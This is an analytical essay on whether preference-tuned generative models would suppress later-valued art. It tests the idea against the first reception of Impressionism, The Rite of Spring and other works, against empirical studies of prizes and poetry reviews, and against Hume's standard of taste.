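Louis Leroy's article, which gave the movement its name, is comic fiction. In the English version reproduced by Art and Context, Leroy visits the show with an imaginary landscape painter, Joseph Vincent, who has won medals under several governments and suffers one shock after another. The article shows which attitudes Leroy expected his readers to recognize, but it is poor evidence of how visitors behaved. Within days, the critic Jules-Antoine Castagnary was using "impressionists" seriously, to explain what the painters were trying to do.

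Some of the attacks were about politics more than brushwork. Critics likened the painters' bright colors to the creed of a nihilist or a Communard, only three years after the army had crushed the Paris Commune, the city's revolutionary government. In his essay "Enemies of Modern Art", the art historian Francis Haskell treats the opponents of new painting as a historical subject in their own right. The critics' motives also matter for the analogy with ratings, because a single score could not show whether a critic objected to a picture's supposed politics or to its unfinished look.

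### The people who bought

A few people bought these paintings from the start. Count Doria bought Cézanne's *The Hanged Man's House* from the 1874 exhibition for 300 francs, which made it one of the most successful works in the show, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Sunrise on Impressionism* (2023). Ernest Hoschedé, a department-store owner, paid 800 francs that year for Monet's *Impression, Sunrise*, which Leroy had joked about. After Hoschedé went bankrupt, the painting sold for 210 francs in 1878.

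The most important buyer was the dealer Paul Durand-Ruel, who began buying from Monet and Camille Pissarro in 1870–71 and bought more than twenty Manets at once in 1872. He then ran short of money and stopped buying for several years. He found a dependable market only after 1886, when he took about 300 pictures to New York. He later said that if he had died at sixty, in the early 1890s, he would have been in debt.

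A dealer's purchase differs from a juror's vote because it is partly a forecast. Durand-Ruel liked the pictures, but he also expected other people to like them eventually. A reward model trained on his purchases would have learned one man's guess about future taste, and for some fifteen years there was little sign in the market that he was right. A developer in 1874 could not have known to choose him over other dealers. We remember Durand-Ruel, and not the dealers who invested in painters nobody now collects, because his guess turned out to be right.

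The Impressionists held eight independent exhibitions between 1874 and 1886. World History Encyclopedia's *The Paris Impressionist Exhibitions, 1874-86* describes how reviews gradually became less hostile and sales increased. Gustave Caillebotte, a painter and wealthy collector who backed the exhibitions, left his collection to the state in his will of 1876, on condition that it hang in the Luxembourg and later in the Louvre. He allowed some twenty years for the public to become ready for it.

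Caillebotte died in 1894, and his estimate was about right. After long negotiations, the state took around 40 of the nearly 70 works and exhibited them in 1897, while members of the Academy of Fine Arts protested. Lack of space at the museum contributed to the rejection of the rest, which older accounts attribute to officials' hostility. (The psychologist James Cutting later used the bequest to study how exposure affects liking.) Count Doria had accepted the Impressionists' work immediately, but the national museums took more than twenty years.

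### Cubism and the Bauhaus

Li lists Cubism and the Bauhaus alongside Impressionism as movements that the art establishment rejected. Cubism comes fairly close to fitting that description. In 1908 the jury of the Salon d'Automne, which included Henri Matisse, turned down landscapes by Georges Braque that are among the first Cubist paintings. But innovators had founded that exhibition only five years earlier as an alternative to the older Salons. The dealer Daniel-Henry Kahnweiler showed Braque's pictures in November 1908, and from 1911 other Cubists exhibited together at the Salon des Indépendants, which had no jury. Pablo Picasso mostly bypassed the Salons and sold to dealers and a few collectors.

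In 1912 the painters in charge of the Cubist room at the Indépendants objected to Marcel Duchamp's *Nude Descending a Staircase* and asked him to change its title. He took the picture home instead. So even a panel of avant-garde artists would not have been a reliable source of ratings for avant-garde art.

The Bauhaus was a school of art and design, so it had no jury to satisfy. The German state of Thuringia funded it from 1919 until a right-wing government cut the money in 1924. The city of Dessau took it in and paid for its famous building. Dessau's council, by then under Nazi control, closed the school in 1932, and it reopened in Berlin for less than a year. The politicians who controlled its budget did it the most damage, and this serious form of rejection has no obvious counterpart in a reward model.

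### What people wrote about *The Rite* in 1913

Sergei Diaghilev's Ballets Russes premiered *The Rite of Spring* in Paris on 29 May 1913. Vaslav Nijinsky choreographed it, and Nicholas Roerich designed the sets and costumes. The ballet depicts a prehistoric Russian tribe and ends with a chosen girl dancing herself to death. History Today's *A Musical Riot* gives the familiar account, drawn from recollections by Stravinsky and the writer Jean Cocteau, in which spectators laughed and booed, admirers shouted abuse back, and the uproar turned into a brawl.

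Reports from the following days confirm that the audience was noisy. Taruskin (2013), in *Resisting The Rite*, quotes Louis Vuillemin's review in the theater journal *Comoedia*, which describes people hissing, whistling and cheering as the curtain went up, or even earlier. On 8 June *The New York Times* reported that Parisians had hissed the ballet. According to its correspondent, the theater's manager, Gabriel Astruc, had turned up the lights because well-known people did not want to be seen booing.

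The evidence of violence is weaker. Tamara Levitz, a musicologist, argues in "Racism at *The Rite*" that the earliest accounts mention no physical fights. Her findings are summarized in Not Another Music History Cliché's *Did Stravinsky's The Rite of Spring incite a riot at its premiere?* (2018). Writers at the time compared the atmosphere to a stormy debate in parliament, the dancers took five curtain calls, and the program continued with another ballet. But Taruskin quotes a letter of early July 1913 in which Stravinsky wrote that "things got as far as fighting". He may have meant only a scuffle, but the letter shows that talk of fighting began within five weeks of the premiere, when there had been little time for a legend to develop.

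### How the disturbance became a riot

Dozens of witnesses left accounts of the premiere, and they contradict one another. In the BBC's *Did The Rite of Spring really spark a riot?*, the historian Esteban Buch accepts that something extraordinary happened but points out that the riot becomes more important in later accounts. In one of the most quoted accounts, from 1915, the American writer Carl Van Vechten recalled a man behind him beating on his head in time to the music. According to The Paris Review's *Spring Fever* (2013), Van Vechten attended only the second performance.

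Historians also relied on the recollections of Stravinsky, Diaghilev, Nijinsky and the conductor, Pierre Monteux. None of these were published before 1935, according to Bibliolore's *The riot at the Rite* (2013), which summarizes research by the musicologist Truman Bullard.

The word "riot" also came late. Not Another Music History Cliché reports that the earliest use Levitz found was in a 1924 review of a New York concert, while Traut (2018), in *Review of Severine Neff, Maureen Carr, and Gretchen Horlacher, eds*, gives 1922. Both dates fit the music's arrival in the United States, where it was first performed in March 1922, according to the Boston Symphony Orchestra's *The Rite of Spring*. Promoters there played up the story of violence.

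Buch looked for the police records of the evening, but the relevant file was missing. He also notes that none of the protesters left an explanation of why they were angry, so everything we know about their motives comes from other people.

### Did the management want an uproar?

Bullard studied the earliest reviews and concluded that the company's management had anticipated the uproar and encouraged it. There is good evidence that it at least expected an argument. On the morning of the premiere, Paris newspapers printed a press release from the theater that promised a new sensation and predicted "heated discussions". Critics had attended a preview the day before. Vuillemin wrote that some people came out of the final rehearsals announcing a musical revolution, while others warned that the Russians took Parisians for fools. By his account, both groups spent the 36 hours before the premiere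 spreading their opinions through the city.

Four days after the premiere, Alfred Capus, a political journalist, complained in *Le Figaro* that the company had used publicity to bully rich snobs into admiring whatever it put on. Taruskin concludes that the publicity caused the audience's bad temper, and that neither the music nor the dancing did. This seems too strong, since Capus, as Taruskin notes, gives no sign of having been in the theater. Nijinsky was also already in dispute, as critics had attacked his choreography for Claude Debussy's *Jeux* two weeks earlier.

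The evidence also does not show that Diaghilev wanted a scandal. His reported remark that it was exactly what he wanted comes from a book of conversations with Stravinsky published in 1959. In a letter of October 1913, Stravinsky complained that Diaghilev had wavered and now thought the public was not ready for the piece. Diaghilev dropped the ballet after its London performances. It needed many extra rehearsals and nineteen more musicians than anything else the company performed, and Taruskin describes it as a bad investment. If Diaghilev had planned a profitable scandal, he would presumably have revived the ballet sooner.

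### The dances, the music or the subject

Vuillemin wrote that when the curtain rose after the short orchestral introduction, the crowd stopped listening so that it could amuse itself with the dancing. Many other reviewers did little more than name Stravinsky as the composer. Taruskin argues that the music on its own never met the same resistance. Serge Koussevitzky conducted it in Moscow and St. Petersburg early in 1914, and the applause annoyed the elderly composer César Cui. On 5 April 1914 Monteux conducted the first concert performance in Paris, which Stravinsky remembered as a triumph.

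That concert does not prove that the dancing was to blame in 1913. The Maclean's article *Did one reportedly bloody night in Paris really change music forever?* (2013) points out that the work's reputation preceded it and that the audience was probably self-selected. People who hated the ballet had little reason to buy a ticket.

Later performances of the complete ballet are a better comparison, because the dances, costumes and music stayed the same. By Taruskin's count, the company performed it three more times in Paris that June and three times in London in July. The Paris Review mentions small disturbances at the second performance, but nothing like the first night happened again. The uproar must therefore have depended partly on the particular crowd, its expectations and the quarrels within it.

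Levitz puts much of the blame on how the audience understood the subject. French audiences had mostly seen comparable dances in comic music-hall acts or at colonial exhibitions, which displayed colonized peoples for entertainment. Aristocrats at the premiere laughed because they had learned to treat such dancing as a joke, and musicians and critics insulted them for it. Buch similarly thinks the idea of showing a primitive society on stage upset people, and that nobody can separate the effect of the music from that of the dancing.

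Levitz also found that many firsthand accounts come from the balcony, where concrete walls made an unusually large orchestra even louder. We do not know whether people in other seats had the same experience. Traut accepts her research but responds that the notes on the page were still new. He is right, but their newness does not show that the audience was protesting against them.

### Hostility without a riot

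Defenders of the traditional story can concede that there was no riot and still keep most of their argument, because a loud part of the first audience plainly rejected the ballet. Stravinsky wrote that autumn that people who had been enthusiastic about his earlier works had turned against this one. One press report describes the applause during the ovation competing with the noise of protesters.

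The reception in London was quieter but not much more admiring. The *Standard*'s reviewer recommended the ballet partly for its "astonishing ugliness", and a writer in *The Lady* found it interesting but condemned it as pretentious. The Paris Review argues that audiences needed only a few weeks to see past the shock and find the beauty in *The Rite*. But audiences may have stopped hissing without starting to enjoy the ballet, and Diaghilev's decision to drop it suggests that demand was weak.

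Full acceptance took longer, partly because the First World War interrupted performances and delayed publication of the music until 1921. Diaghilev revived the ballet in 1920 with new dances by Léonide Massine, and Paris received it warmly. At the 1924 New York concert, a few people hissed, but most of the audience applauded for a long time. By the 1950s the music was a fixture of concert programs and university courses.

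Nijinsky's dances fared much worse. After 1913 nobody staged them again until 1987, when the Joffrey Ballet performed a reconstruction by the choreographer Millicent Hodson. This part of the history comes closest to what critics of preference tuning fear, because the rejected work almost disappeared and later audiences can judge only an approximation of it. A dance that nobody performs is much harder to recover than a neglected score, which musicians can still read and play, and a picture that a tuned model never makes can't be recovered.

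A concert in Vienna on 31 March 1913 is a better example of an audience rejecting modern music itself. Fighting broke out during the concert, which Arnold Schoenberg conducted, and the concert ended before the last item on the program. The music included two of Alban Berg's *Altenberg Lieder*, a set of songs that nobody performed in full until the 1950s.

The scandal in Paris also contributed to the later esteem for *The Rite*. Taruskin argues that the Romantic tradition treated public resistance as a sign of genius, so the legend of the first night protected the work's standing among scholars after it became popular. Concertgoers who had read about the scandal expected something dreadful and were pleasantly surprised. This partly supports Li's claim that rejection plays a part in how movements form, but rejection can help only a work that somebody has made and shown.

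### Whose judgments a reward model would have learned

Suppose a developer in 1874 had trained a reward model on pairs of paintings. One natural pair would be Claude Monet's *Impression, Sunrise* and Jean-Léon Gérôme's *L'Éminence grise*, a detailed historical scene that won the Salon's medal of honor that year. A 150th-anniversary exhibition hung the two together, and Cox remarks that it now takes work to make the Gérôme exciting. Nobody took a vote in 1874, but we can imagine that 10% of jurors, 50% of newspaper critics and 70% of the few collectors who bought Impressionist work would have chosen the Monet.

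With β = 0.1, tuning on the jurors' votes would cut the odds of a picture like the Monet, relative to one like the Gérôme, by a factor of about 3.5 billion. Tuning on the critics' votes would leave those odds unchanged, and tuning on the collectors' votes would multiply them by about 4,800. Only the choice of raters differs among the three cases. The general public would have had almost no influence, because so few people saw the independent exhibition.

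Some of today's methods for cleaning data would probably have favored the jury. A developer in 1874 who tested annotators against professional artists, as Ma and colleagues did, would naturally have chosen Salon medalists. Ma and colleagues' agreement filter would then have removed the pairs on which critics disagreed, and an engagement rule like StoryReward's might well have excluded the exhibition because it had only 3,500 visitors.

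The main difficulty with *The Rite* is deciding what the audience was rating. A score for the evening of 29 May 1913 would combine the music, the dances, the costumes, the publicity and the behavior of people nearby. A reward model for music trained on that score would have given Stravinsky's music a low score, although the same music succeeded in concert ten months later. Annotators today usually judge alone and without an advertising campaign, which avoids some of these problems. They could also rate the music and the dancing separately, which nobody did in 1913.

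The retrospective test described earlier, in which a model trained on old judgments scores works whose later reputation is known, would also need to specify whose later judgment counts. Taruskin recalls that when he was a student, about fifty years before he wrote, universities taught Schoenberg and Anton Webern, but their music was rarely heard in concert halls. Audiences applauded Sergei Rachmaninoff, whom professors hardly mentioned. *The Rite* would count as a success with either group, but Schoenberg would only if scholars were the judges.

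## How often first judgements and later ones differ

The reception of the Impressionists and of *The Rite of Spring* is well known partly because it makes a good story, so these cases are a poor guide to how common such reversals are. To measure that, researchers need samples of works chosen without regard to how their reputations turned out. Such samples exist for operas, films, novels and poems.

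### Why collections of bad reviews mislead

The best-known collection of mistaken criticism is *Lexicon of Musical Invective* (1953), in which the conductor and writer Nicolas Slonimsky reprinted attacks on composers from Beethoven onwards, openly choosing unfair ones. The book shows that critics abused Brahms, Wagner and Debussy, but it leaves out friendly reviews of the same composers and harsh reviews of composers nobody plays any more. Slonimsky also estimated that a shocking piece takes about forty years to become a masterpiece, but he could only have based that figure on pieces that did become masterpieces.

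Publishing has such stories too. Ginsburgh and Weyers (2013), in *Nominees, winners, and losers*, recall that André Gide turned down the first volume of Proust's *In Search of Lost Time* for the publisher Gallimard, and that Simon and Schuster rejected John Kennedy Toole's *A Confederacy of Dunces*, which won a Pulitzer Prize in 1981, twelve years after Toole's death. These stories don't show how often publishers misjudge manuscripts, because people don't retell the rejections of manuscripts that were never published.

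Selection can hide mistakes as well as exaggerate how common they are. We know about Toole's novel only because his mother kept looking for a publisher after he died, and if she had thrown it out, no one would count the rejection as an error. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, some of the finest music of its time, especially opera, has vanished completely because almost no operas were published before the end of the eighteenth century. So we can't use anecdotes to estimate what share of rejections were mistakes, and we can't even be sure whether they make that share look too high or too low.

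### Most masterpieces rejected, most rejections right

Even with a complete list of canonical works that first audiences rejected, we would need to know how often those audiences rejected works that never became canonical. This table uses invented numbers to illustrate the problem. Of 10,000 works, 100 become canonical, and first audiences reject 60% of those and 70% of the rest.

| | First rejected | First accepted | Total |
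|---|---|---|---|
| Become canonical | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Do not | 6,930 | 2,970 | 9,900 |
| Total | 6,990 | 3,010 | 10,000 |

A rejected work has a 0.86% chance of becoming canonical (60 in 6,990), compared with 1.33% for an accepted work and 1% on average. Rejection is therefore a mildly bad sign in this example, even though first audiences rejected most of the future canon. If they had rejected only 50% of the forgotten works, a rejected work's chance would have been 1.2%, and rejection would have been a mildly good sign. Whether rejection is a good or bad sign thus depends on how often first audiences rejected works that are now forgotten, which collections like Slonimsky's omit.

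Suppose that a generator makes works in these proportions, and that tuning removes everything first audiences would reject without changing the rest. Out of 10,000 new works, about 133 would become canonical instead of 100. Tuning would have increased the supply of lasting work, even though 60 of the original 100 were of kinds the generator no longer makes. This is consistent with the argument in premises, which concludes only that tuning makes *some* later-valued work rarer, but nothing in that argument supports the further claim that tuning reduces the total.

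### Operas and painters

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton studied 496 operas by 55 composers, dating from 1607 to 1938, in "Fickle fashion versus immortal fame" (1998). According to the summary in Simonton's *Abstracts 1-199*, he compared two measures of each opera's initial reception with seven measures of its present status. Operas that did better at first tended to do better now on all seven. He also tested whether this agreement stays constant, fades with time or rises and falls in cycles, and found that it is cyclical. First audiences in some periods therefore predicted present taste better than those in others, and more recent audiences were not always the better predictors.

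An average tendency allows many exceptions, such as Bizet's *Carmen*, which reviewers attacked in 1875. Some of the agreement may also be self-fulfilling, because a successful premiere leads to revivals and printed scores, while a failure can keep later audiences from hearing the work at all. A sample built around 55 composers also probably contains few works by forgotten composers.

Simonton's result also doesn't show whether first audiences were worse at judging original operas than conventional ones, which matters more for avant-garde work than the overall trend. A measure from his earlier paper, *Thematic fame, melodic originality, and musical zeitgeist*, could help. Simonton (1980) used a computer to score how unusual the note-to-note steps were in 15,618 themes by 479 classical composers, first against the whole repertoire and then against the music of each theme's own time. With a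 score like the second one, researchers could identify unconventional works without relying on their reception, then compare reversals of judgement among conventional and unconventional works.

The longest comparison for painters begins with Roger de Piles, a French critic who scored 56 of them in 1708. He gave each painter up to 20 points each for composition, drawing, color and expression, as the economist Victor Ginsburgh describes in *Awards, Success and Aesthetic Quality in the Arts* (2003). In "Taste Endures!" (2013), Kathryn Graddy found that the painters he scored higher did better in both later prices and later critical opinion. But most of the painters were long dead by 1708, so de Piles was not a first judge of their work. He gave Caravaggio zero for expression, and Caravaggio's reputation did not fully recover until the twentieth century.

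### Prizes and later standing

Prizes are easier to study, because the judges decide soon after a work appears and leave a dated record. Ginsburgh compared the best-picture Oscars for films of 1950–1980 with three lists of the hundred best films, all from the late 1990s. Of the 31 winners, 20 appear on at least one list and about a quarter appear on all three. (Ginsburgh's text describes these figures as the share of listed films that won, but the lists include 77 films from those years, so the 31 must be the winners.) In 18 of the 31 years, another film did better on the lists than the winner. The Golden Globes did worse, with 45 of their 65 winners on none of the lists.

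Ginsburgh concludes that awards predict lasting quality poorly, but his income figures suggest that the first audiences judged somewhat better than that conclusion implies. Films on all three lists had earned roughly 80% more in theaters, relative to the top earner of their year, than films on none. The true gap is probably larger, because unlisted films entered the sample only if they had an award nomination or very high earnings.

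Ginsburgh and Weyers later extended the comparison to 66 Oscar ceremonies and 15 lists. The film that now appears on the most lists won in 23 of those years, lost as a nominee in 18 and wasn't nominated in 25. They present this as a failure, but they could not establish how many films were in the running. If there were only 100 a year, a random choice would pick the top film about once in a hundred ceremonies, while the Academy picked it about once in three. They also report that winners appear on an average of 3.9 lists and other nominees on 4.5, but the comparison is unfair because the second figure counts only the best of each year's losers, picked with hindsight. Simonton (2004) found that film awards went together with higher ratings in later movie guides, and that an Oscar win added information beyond a nomination.

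The films that the Academy missed are also not mainly avant-garde. *Vertigo*, which is on all 15 lists, was not nominated for best picture, and neither were *King Kong*, *Singin' in the Rain*, *Some Like It Hot* or *Psycho*. Several of these were hits that a reward model trained on ticket sales would have scored well, so they are evidence against one panel of experts, not against popular taste.

Ginsburgh and Weyers propose naming five winners without ranking them. If the Academy had honored all its nominees equally, it would have included the top film in 41 of the 66 years instead of 23. Like weaker tuning, this approach would also let through more work that did not last.

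For the Booker Prize, a British award for novels, lasting interest was measured by the number of new editions published between 11 and 20 years after the prize. Between 1969 and 1981, at least one losing shortlisted novel outdid the winner in eight years, and the winner came out ahead in three. The first winner, P. H. Newby's *Something to Answer For*, had no new editions in that period. This comparison again sets one winner against the best of several losers. Ginsburgh concedes that prize novels might look better beside ordinary books. Public Books' *Who Cares about Literary Prizes?* compared 70 novels shortlisted for major prizes with other novels. At first sight, interest from scholars and from users of the book site Goodreads was spread much the same way in both groups, and some winners had attracted almost none.

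The Queen Elisabeth piano competition in Brussels offers better evidence about cause and effect, because its twelve finalists play in an order drawn at random, over six evenings. In eleven competitions between 1952 and 1991, 24% of those who played on the first three evenings finished in the top four, against 42% of those who played on the last three. Every finalist plays a concerto written for the occasion, which the jurors have never heard before. Ginsburgh suggests that the jurors become less severe as they get used to it. If he is right, the concerto's unfamiliarity lowered the scores of the pianists who played early.

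The random order also helps separate the effect of a verdict from that of talent. Ginsburgh used it to estimate that finishing one place higher raised a pianist's later rating from critics by about 2.4 points out of 48. The estimate also relies on the pianist's sex, which is questionable because critics may have treated men and women differently. But if early verdicts do create later reputations, some of the agreement between first and later judges in all these studies comes from the first judges' influence rather than their foresight.

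### A model of what reviewers noticed

Prize juries choose among works that somebody has already singled out. Underwood and Sellers (2016), in *The Longue Durée of Literary Prestige*, studied how poetry that attracted notice differed from poetry that did not. They collected 360 volumes of English-language verse that 14 selective British and American periodicals had noticed between 1820 and 1919, nearly all of them in reviews. For comparison, they drew another 360 at random from HathiTrust, a digital library that combines the collections of large, mainly American, libraries. They excluded authors already in the reviewed group, and most of the random volumes were obscure.

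They then trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into groups, to tell the two sets apart. It used only the relative frequencies of the 3,200 most common words. The method, logistic regression, gives every word a positive or negative weight, and combines them as

P(reviewed) = 1 / [1 + exp(−s)], with s = b + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₃₂₀₀f₃₂₀₀

where each f is the frequency of a word in the volume, each w is that word's weight and b is a constant. The Bradley-Terry model uses the same curve, with the difference between two works' scores in place of s. This makes the classifier a close historical relative of a reward model, though a much cruder one. It learned from a yes-or-no label for each volume instead of comparisons between pairs.

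To make sure that the classifier was not just recognizing authors, Underwood and Sellers trained 636 versions, each without one author's books, and tested each version on the missing author. The predictions were right for 77.5% of volumes, compared with 50% for guessing. When they let the cutoff rise with the date of publication, accuracy reached 79.2%. They also showed single pages to professors and graduate students of the period's literature, who guessed correctly 64% of the time. The comparison was uneven because the classifier had whole volumes, but the difference between the groups was clearly not obvious to the eye.

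Concrete and rather bleak language, including words like "hollow", "blank" and "bitter", raised a volume's score, while "homes", "kindness", "valour" and frequent use of "we" and "our" lowered it. Many of the lowest-scoring volumes were religious or patriotic verse meant to inspire. The general pattern is more trustworthy than the effect of any single word. Schmidt (2016), in *Feature Reduction on the Underwood-Sellars corpus*, reports that Andrew Goldstone reproduced the result with about 77% accuracy using only 219 words, and that Scott Enderle beat the original accuracy with 400. If such different sets of words work about equally well, the weight on any one word means little. Goldstone warned against interpreting lists of top words for this reason.

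### Testing old taste on later poems

Underwood and Sellers expected literary standards to change quickly, so for *How quickly do literary standards change?* (2015) they first trained a separate model for each twenty-year period. They thought prominent poets might share Byron's gloom in the 1820s and an interest in history in the 1850s. A single model for the whole century worked better. When they trained on only one quarter of the century and tested on all of it, accuracy still averaged 76.8%. The same weights that separate a volume by Byron from obscure verse of 1821 also separate T. S. Eliot's *Prufrock and Other Observations* from obscure verse of 1917.

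Later volumes also tended to score higher than earlier ones, whether or not reviewers had noticed them. A model trained on poetry from 1845–69 rated poetry from the 1870s as more likely to be reviewed than the poetry it was trained on. Underwood and Sellers suggest that poets may have imitated and slightly exaggerated whatever had made earlier poets successful. They caution that the cause could also run the other way, with readers defining good poetry by contrast with what already seemed old-fashioned. On their account, the modernists' insistence on concrete images may have continued a long trend instead of breaking with tradition.

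This counts against the claim that fitting present taste always works against later taste. Optimizing for mid-Victorian preferences would have pushed poetry in the direction it actually took, at least in vocabulary. Optimization tends to exaggerate whatever the score rewards, and Victorian and modernist poets seem to have done something similar on their own.

The classifier had no information about rhyme, meter or word order, however, so it could detect free verse, the most disputed innovation of the period, only through word choice. A poem could break every rule of form and still score well for using words like "breath" and "shadows". A reward model that processes whole texts might detect the broken form and penalize it. The stability that Underwood and Sellers found may therefore apply to word choice and not to taste as a whole.

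The accuracy figure also depends on having equal numbers of reviewed and random volumes. Suppose, hypothetically, that one volume in twenty was reviewed and that the classifier is right 79% of the time about both groups. Among 1,000 volumes, it would pick out about 40 of the 50 reviewed ones and about 200 others, so only one pick in six would be right. A high score also doesn't show that a poem is good, since a page that repeated "hollow" and "blank" would presumably score very well.

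Some of the classifier's accuracy comes from nationality. The random volumes are mainly from American libraries and include many obscure American poets, and the classifier classified 83.5% of American and Canadian volumes correctly but only 74.7% of British and Irish ones. Its accuracy was only 66.7% for volumes from before 1840, when the stylistic difference between the two groups seems to have been weaker. Women made up about a quarter of each group, and the predictions were as accurate for them as for men.

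### Notice is not approval

The main limit of Underwood and Sellers's study is that it counts a review as a mark of distinction even if the reviewer hated the book. By that standard, the critics' attacks on Manet's *Olympia* in 1865 would count as marks of distinction. The study can therefore show that editors' sense of what deserved attention changed slowly, but not how often reviewers attacked books that later readers admired. Underwood and Sellers did record reviewers' opinions where these were clear, and found that favorable reviews were weakly associated with higher scores.

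The choice of periodicals may have introduced hindsight, since Underwood and Sellers began by asking present-day scholars which ones mattered. Two of the periodicals, *Poetry* and *The Egoist*, championed new writing and account for 49 of the 360 reviewed volumes, all from the 1910s. Eliot became an assistant editor of *The Egoist* in 1917, and its press published *Prufrock*. For that decade, the "reviewed" label partly reflects the taste of the innovators' own circle, much as Durand-Ruel's purchases would have done for the Impressionists. A classifier trained on what newspapers printed for a mass readership might not have matched later judgements as well.

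*Finding the great divide* (Underwood, 2017) extended the work to fiction from 1850 to 1949. Accuracy was lower, at about 72.5%, but it rose to 83% when the reviews came only from little magazines, the small journals that published much experimental writing. Taste at these magazines was evidently more uniform than in the wider literary press, and a reward model could presumably learn it more easily. Underwood also estimated each author's sales. In 1850–74, authors with high predicted prestige usually sold well too. By 1925–49 the connection was weak, and writers such as James Joyce and Zora Neale Hurston had critical prestige without enormous sales. Book buyers' choices would therefore have been a much less reliable guide to critics' judgements in the 1930s than in the Victorian period.

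None of this compares the early and later reputations of the same books. Underwood and Sellers come closest when they mention a Stanford project that defined prestige by twentieth-century criticism, whose standards seemed compatible with those of the nineteenth-century reviewers. In *Operationalizing Canonicity*, Barré (2023) defined the French literary canon by present-day reception, especially by what schools teach. Models of the texts predicted which works belonged to it with 70–74% accuracy, so later standing is about as predictable from a book's text as early notice is. A direct test would check whether unconventional books are overrepresented among those on which reviewers and later critics disagree. Some of the material for this is public, since *Code, data, and metadata to support replication of the results* lets anyone rerun the poetry models by quarter-century or on canonical works.

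### If a few exceptions matter most

Defenders of the argument can accept that first judgments are usually right and still object to preference optimization if the few mistakes involve unusually important works. Counting canonical works treats them all as equal, but a work like *The Rite of Spring* influences hundreds of later composers. Losing one such work could be worse than losing dozens of accomplished but less influential ones.

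Suppose that, in the invented example, five of the 100 canonical works found movements, that first audiences rejected all five, and that each is worth 20 units, while every other canonical work is worth one. The 6,990 rejected works are then worth 155 units in total and the 3,010 accepted ones 40. A rejected work is therefore worth about two thirds more on average than an accepted one, although it is still less likely to become canonical. Rejected works have the higher average value once a founding work is worth more than about eight times as much as an ordinary canonical one.

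That conclusion holds only if first audiences rejected founding works more often than other works. If they had rejected three of the five, roughly in line with the rest of the canon, an accepted work would again be worth more on average. Li makes this claim with a list of refused movements, but he selected them the way Slonimsky selected reviews. Simonton, Ginsburgh, and Underwood and Sellers drew better samples but did not measure influence. The rate at which first audiences rejected the most influential works, compared with everything else, is therefore still unknown.

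It is also unclear how much a single loss would matter. If poets were already moving towards concrete images, someone else might have written poems similar to Eliot's. But Nijinsky's choreography suggests that a replacement doesn't always appear.

Even if the exceptions matter as much as their defenders believe, they are hard to protect because nobody knows in advance which works they are. A developer who kept a random tenth of the 6,990 rejected works would have to store 699 of them and show them to people, and would save an average of 0.5 founding works.

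## Whether later approval shows that the first judgement was wrong

To count a rejection as a mistake, we have to trust later judges over earlier ones. Crowds jeered at *Olympia* in 1865 and museum visitors admire it now, but the disagreement doesn't show which audience was right. A reward model fitted to the first raters is inaccurate if later approval is better evidence of quality, and only out of date if it isn't.

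### Hume's judges and the test of time

David Hume begins his essay "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757) with the view that nobody can be wrong about matters of taste. On this view "all sentiment is right", because a feeling of pleasure, unlike a belief, refers to nothing beyond itself. A rater who votes for the picture she likes better is expressing a sentiment of this kind, so her liking can't be false, even if she votes carelessly.

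Hume thought people abandon this view when the gap in quality is wide. He said that anyone who ranked John Ogilby, a minor poet and translator, with Milton would seem as foolish as someone who thought a molehill was as high as Tenerife. His standard is the joint verdict of "true judges", who have good sense, delicate perception, practice, wide experience of comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. To explain delicacy, he retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a cask. One detects leather and the other iron. Everybody laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds a key on a leather strap, which shows that both were right. If the group's judgements had been collected in a preference dataset, the people who laughed would have outvoted the two tasters.

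Nothing in a painting can prove that a judgement of it was right, and the closest thing to proof that Hume offers is the test of time. Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome, and still pleased them in Paris and London two thousand years later. Authority or prejudice can make a bad poet fashionable for a while, but his reputation fades once foreigners or later generations read the poems. Good work can also suffer at first, because "envy and jealousy have too much place in a narrow circle". Once the rivals have died and the quarrels have ended, readers respond to the work itself.

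Hume scholars disagree about how the judges and the test are related. Friday (1998), in *Hume's Sceptical Standard of Taste*, points out that Hume's essay seems to contain several standards, although Hume keeps implying there is only one. If the true judges are the standard, a developer could in principle hire some today, but if survival is the standard, the developer has to wait.

A little statistics shows why waiting might help. Suppose that each person's rating of a work is

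rating = m + b + e

where m is the work's merit, b is a prejudice for or against it that everyone in that period shares, and e is the rater's own quirk. With T periods, n raters in each, and prejudices that are independent from one period to the next, the average rating has an error variance of

σ_b² / T + σ_e² / (nT)

where σ_b² and σ_e² are the variances of the shared prejudice and of the quirks. More raters shrink only the second term. A developer with a million votes from a single year has T = 1, so the first term keeps its full size, whereas ten independent periods would cut it to a tenth. A reward model trained on early ratings learns m + b and has no means of separating the two.

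Agreement among raters doesn't solve this, because people who share a prejudice agree with one another. Ma and colleagues' 95% filter would remove many quirks but leave the prejudice in place. *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026), a paper on the economic value of machine-written text, suggests that we can expect participants to agree if preference training has encoded a universal standard of taste. But they would also agree if they all shared a prejudice.

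But the periods may not be independent. Hume's contemporaries read Homer at school because earlier generations had admired him. If the prejudices of any two periods have correlation ρ, the first term becomes σ_b² × [1 + (T − 1)ρ] / T. With ρ = 0.5, 55% of the original variance remains after ten periods, and adding more periods would never bring it below half. Readers who already know a work's reputation therefore provide much weaker evidence than readers who don't, which is a good reason for Hume to mention foreigners as well as posterity.

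Hume's own record is mixed. He thought Joseph Addison was as obviously superior to John Bunyan as Milton was to Ogilby, but many later readers have put *The Pilgrim's Progress* well above Addison's essays. This reversal is consistent with both a defender of the test saying that time corrected Hume and a skeptic saying that taste merely changed. Hume also accepted that some differences in taste involve no error. A man might prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and Hume saw no standard for choosing between such preferences.

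### Two developments of Hume

In "Hume's Standard of Taste: The Real Problem" (2002), Jerrold Levinson asks why someone who is happy with the art she already enjoys should care what Hume's judges prefer. His answer starts from masterpieces that have lasted across periods and cultures. People who reliably appreciate these works have shown that they can find unusually rewarding experiences in art, so when they like another work, that is a sign it may offer her more than she gets now.

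A developer could immediately use the test of time to qualify raters, by requiring annotators to show that they appreciate established masterpieces, but this skill may not carry over to work that breaks the conventions those masterpieces established. The Salon's jurors would have passed easily, since they revered Titian. Manet based the pose of *Olympia* on Titian's *Venus of Urbino*, and a viewer who loved the Titian could take the Manet as an insult to it.

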